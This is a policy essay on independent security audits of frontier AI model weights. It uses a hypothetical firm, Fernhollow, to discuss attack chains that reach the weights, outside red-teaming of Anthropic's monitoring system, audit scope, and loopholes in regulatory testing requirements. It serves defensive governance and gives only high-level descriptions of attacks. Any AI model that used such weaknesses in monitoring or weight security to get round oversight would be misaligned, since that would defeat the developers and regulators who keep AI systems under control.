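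An independent reviewer who reads the full text can reduce this difficulty. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on reviewer selection and access. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

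An outside tester employed by METR spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, according to ai.rud.is. The public can know this much about the test without being shown how to repeat the attacks.

Fernhollow could publish something similar after completing its repairs:

> The audit considered criminal groups and ordinary employees as attackers. There were three copies of the weights, two of them unauthorised. Two paths to the weights were open at the start, and both were closed and retested within 40 days. Two independent layers of protection were claimed; neither held at first, and both held on retest. Testing took 60 tester-days, with full access to designs. The audit did not cover bribery or the cloud provider's staff.

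This reveals that Fernhollow had made serious mistakes, but it gives an attacker little help because the paths are closed. The list of untested areas is more sensitive, but an attacker might guess those areas anyway, and without the list customers could assume the testers had tried everything. If the company can't yet repair a weakness, it could delay the public summary and tell a regulator immediately.

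### Frequent changes and scarce testers

A network can change long before anyone reads the audit. Suppose Fernhollow's weekly changes have a 2 percent chance of opening a path to the weights. The chance that at least one path opens within a year is

1 − 0.98⁵² ≈ 0.65, or 65 percent.

If a path opens at a random time and annual audits are the only way to find it, it stays open for an average of six months before discovery. Rebuilding the graph every night would cut the average time to discovery to half a day for paths the graph can represent. Fernhollow could also block any change that creates a new path to the weights until somebody reviews it.

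Skilled testers can't repeat their work every night, so Fernhollow should use them after major changes, such as a new data centre or a new way to run the model, and for attack routes that programs test poorly. The need for skilled testers will probably grow. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its exposure to increase as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies. It also expects weights to become a more attractive target as it closes other ways to copy or misuse its models.

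Governments could supply some of the testers, and CISA's red-team tests are a precedent for this. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting, even in a system that otherwise relies on self-regulation.

### Who sets the scope

A rule could require the audit to cover every copy of the weights and every system, account and supplier with a path to a copy, rather than letting the company choose the scope. The auditor could work out this scope from the graph and explain any exclusion in the public summary.

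Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, including multifactor login, code review by several people and penetration testing. Both companies could meet this useful minimum and still leave a path between them, like the one CISA's team used to move from one federal agency to its partners. The contract also needs to let testers move from one company's systems to the other's, or require both companies to supply data for a joint attack graph.

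The people who receive the findings may also want to release the model soon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee provides a check from outside management, but it can judge only the attack paths it is told about. An auditor who reports directly to the committee, and to a regulator if one exists, would be harder to ignore.

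Anthropic's 2025 security standard came fairly close to an audit that accounts for chains. It called for independent checks of the company's threat model, an audit of a sample of controls, and regular, broad tests by well-known red teams. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had found the standard's lists of required controls "overly rigid", and it now relies more on general goals. A goal such as protecting the weights from most attackers describes the whole system better than a list can, but it gives an auditor less to enforce unless someone specifies which tests would show that the company had missed it.

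### What a rule would have to require

Other industries offer some guidance. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that such a system needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and penalties or other means of enforcement. When one of these was weak, companies were less likely to comply and left more gaps in their security.

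Testing for attack paths could likewise achieve little, even with excellent testers, if the regulator had no power to order repairs. A regulator with that power could still miss a path if its requirements covered only individual controls.

Mitch and colleagues outline three compliance systems for AI. The strictest combines government penetration tests with in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors might notice an unlocked door that no network graph includes, and a whistleblower might know about a forgotten backup. Only this system explicitly aims to stop hostile states, but Mitch and colleagues also expect it to cost companies the most. An industry-run certificate would cost less, but the body running it might set weaker standards to attract members.

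AI developers already have to explain how their practices fit new laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that describes how it aligns with requirements including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such a document can match every requirement to a practice without showing whether someone could get from a laptop to the weights.

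Legal definitions can also create a gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal thresholds based on computing power, which the company's older Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on. Suppose a law covers only Fernhollow's largest model, but a smaller one runs on the same servers. An attacker could enter through the smaller model's systems, so an audit of the larger model has to include those systems.

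OpenAI has proposed that governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that use them and individual users to secure the systems they control. It also supports independent assessments. This division of responsibility makes it clear who must repair each system, but someone also has to test the routes that pass from one party to another.

How much a law achieves against attack chains depends largely on how it words the duty to test:

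| Requirement | How a company could comply without testing a path to the weights |
|---|---|
| Publish security practices | List its controls |
| Have an independent audit every year | Ask the auditor to inspect each control separately |
| Have a penetration test every year | Limit the test to its public website |
| Have outsiders try to reach the weights from an employee's laptop | It couldn't, but it could choose an unusually well-protected laptop |

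Even the last requirement should therefore let the testers choose the laptop. It should also make the company repeat the test after the repairs, because the second and third failures at Fernhollow were discovered only after Fernhollow had closed the first path.
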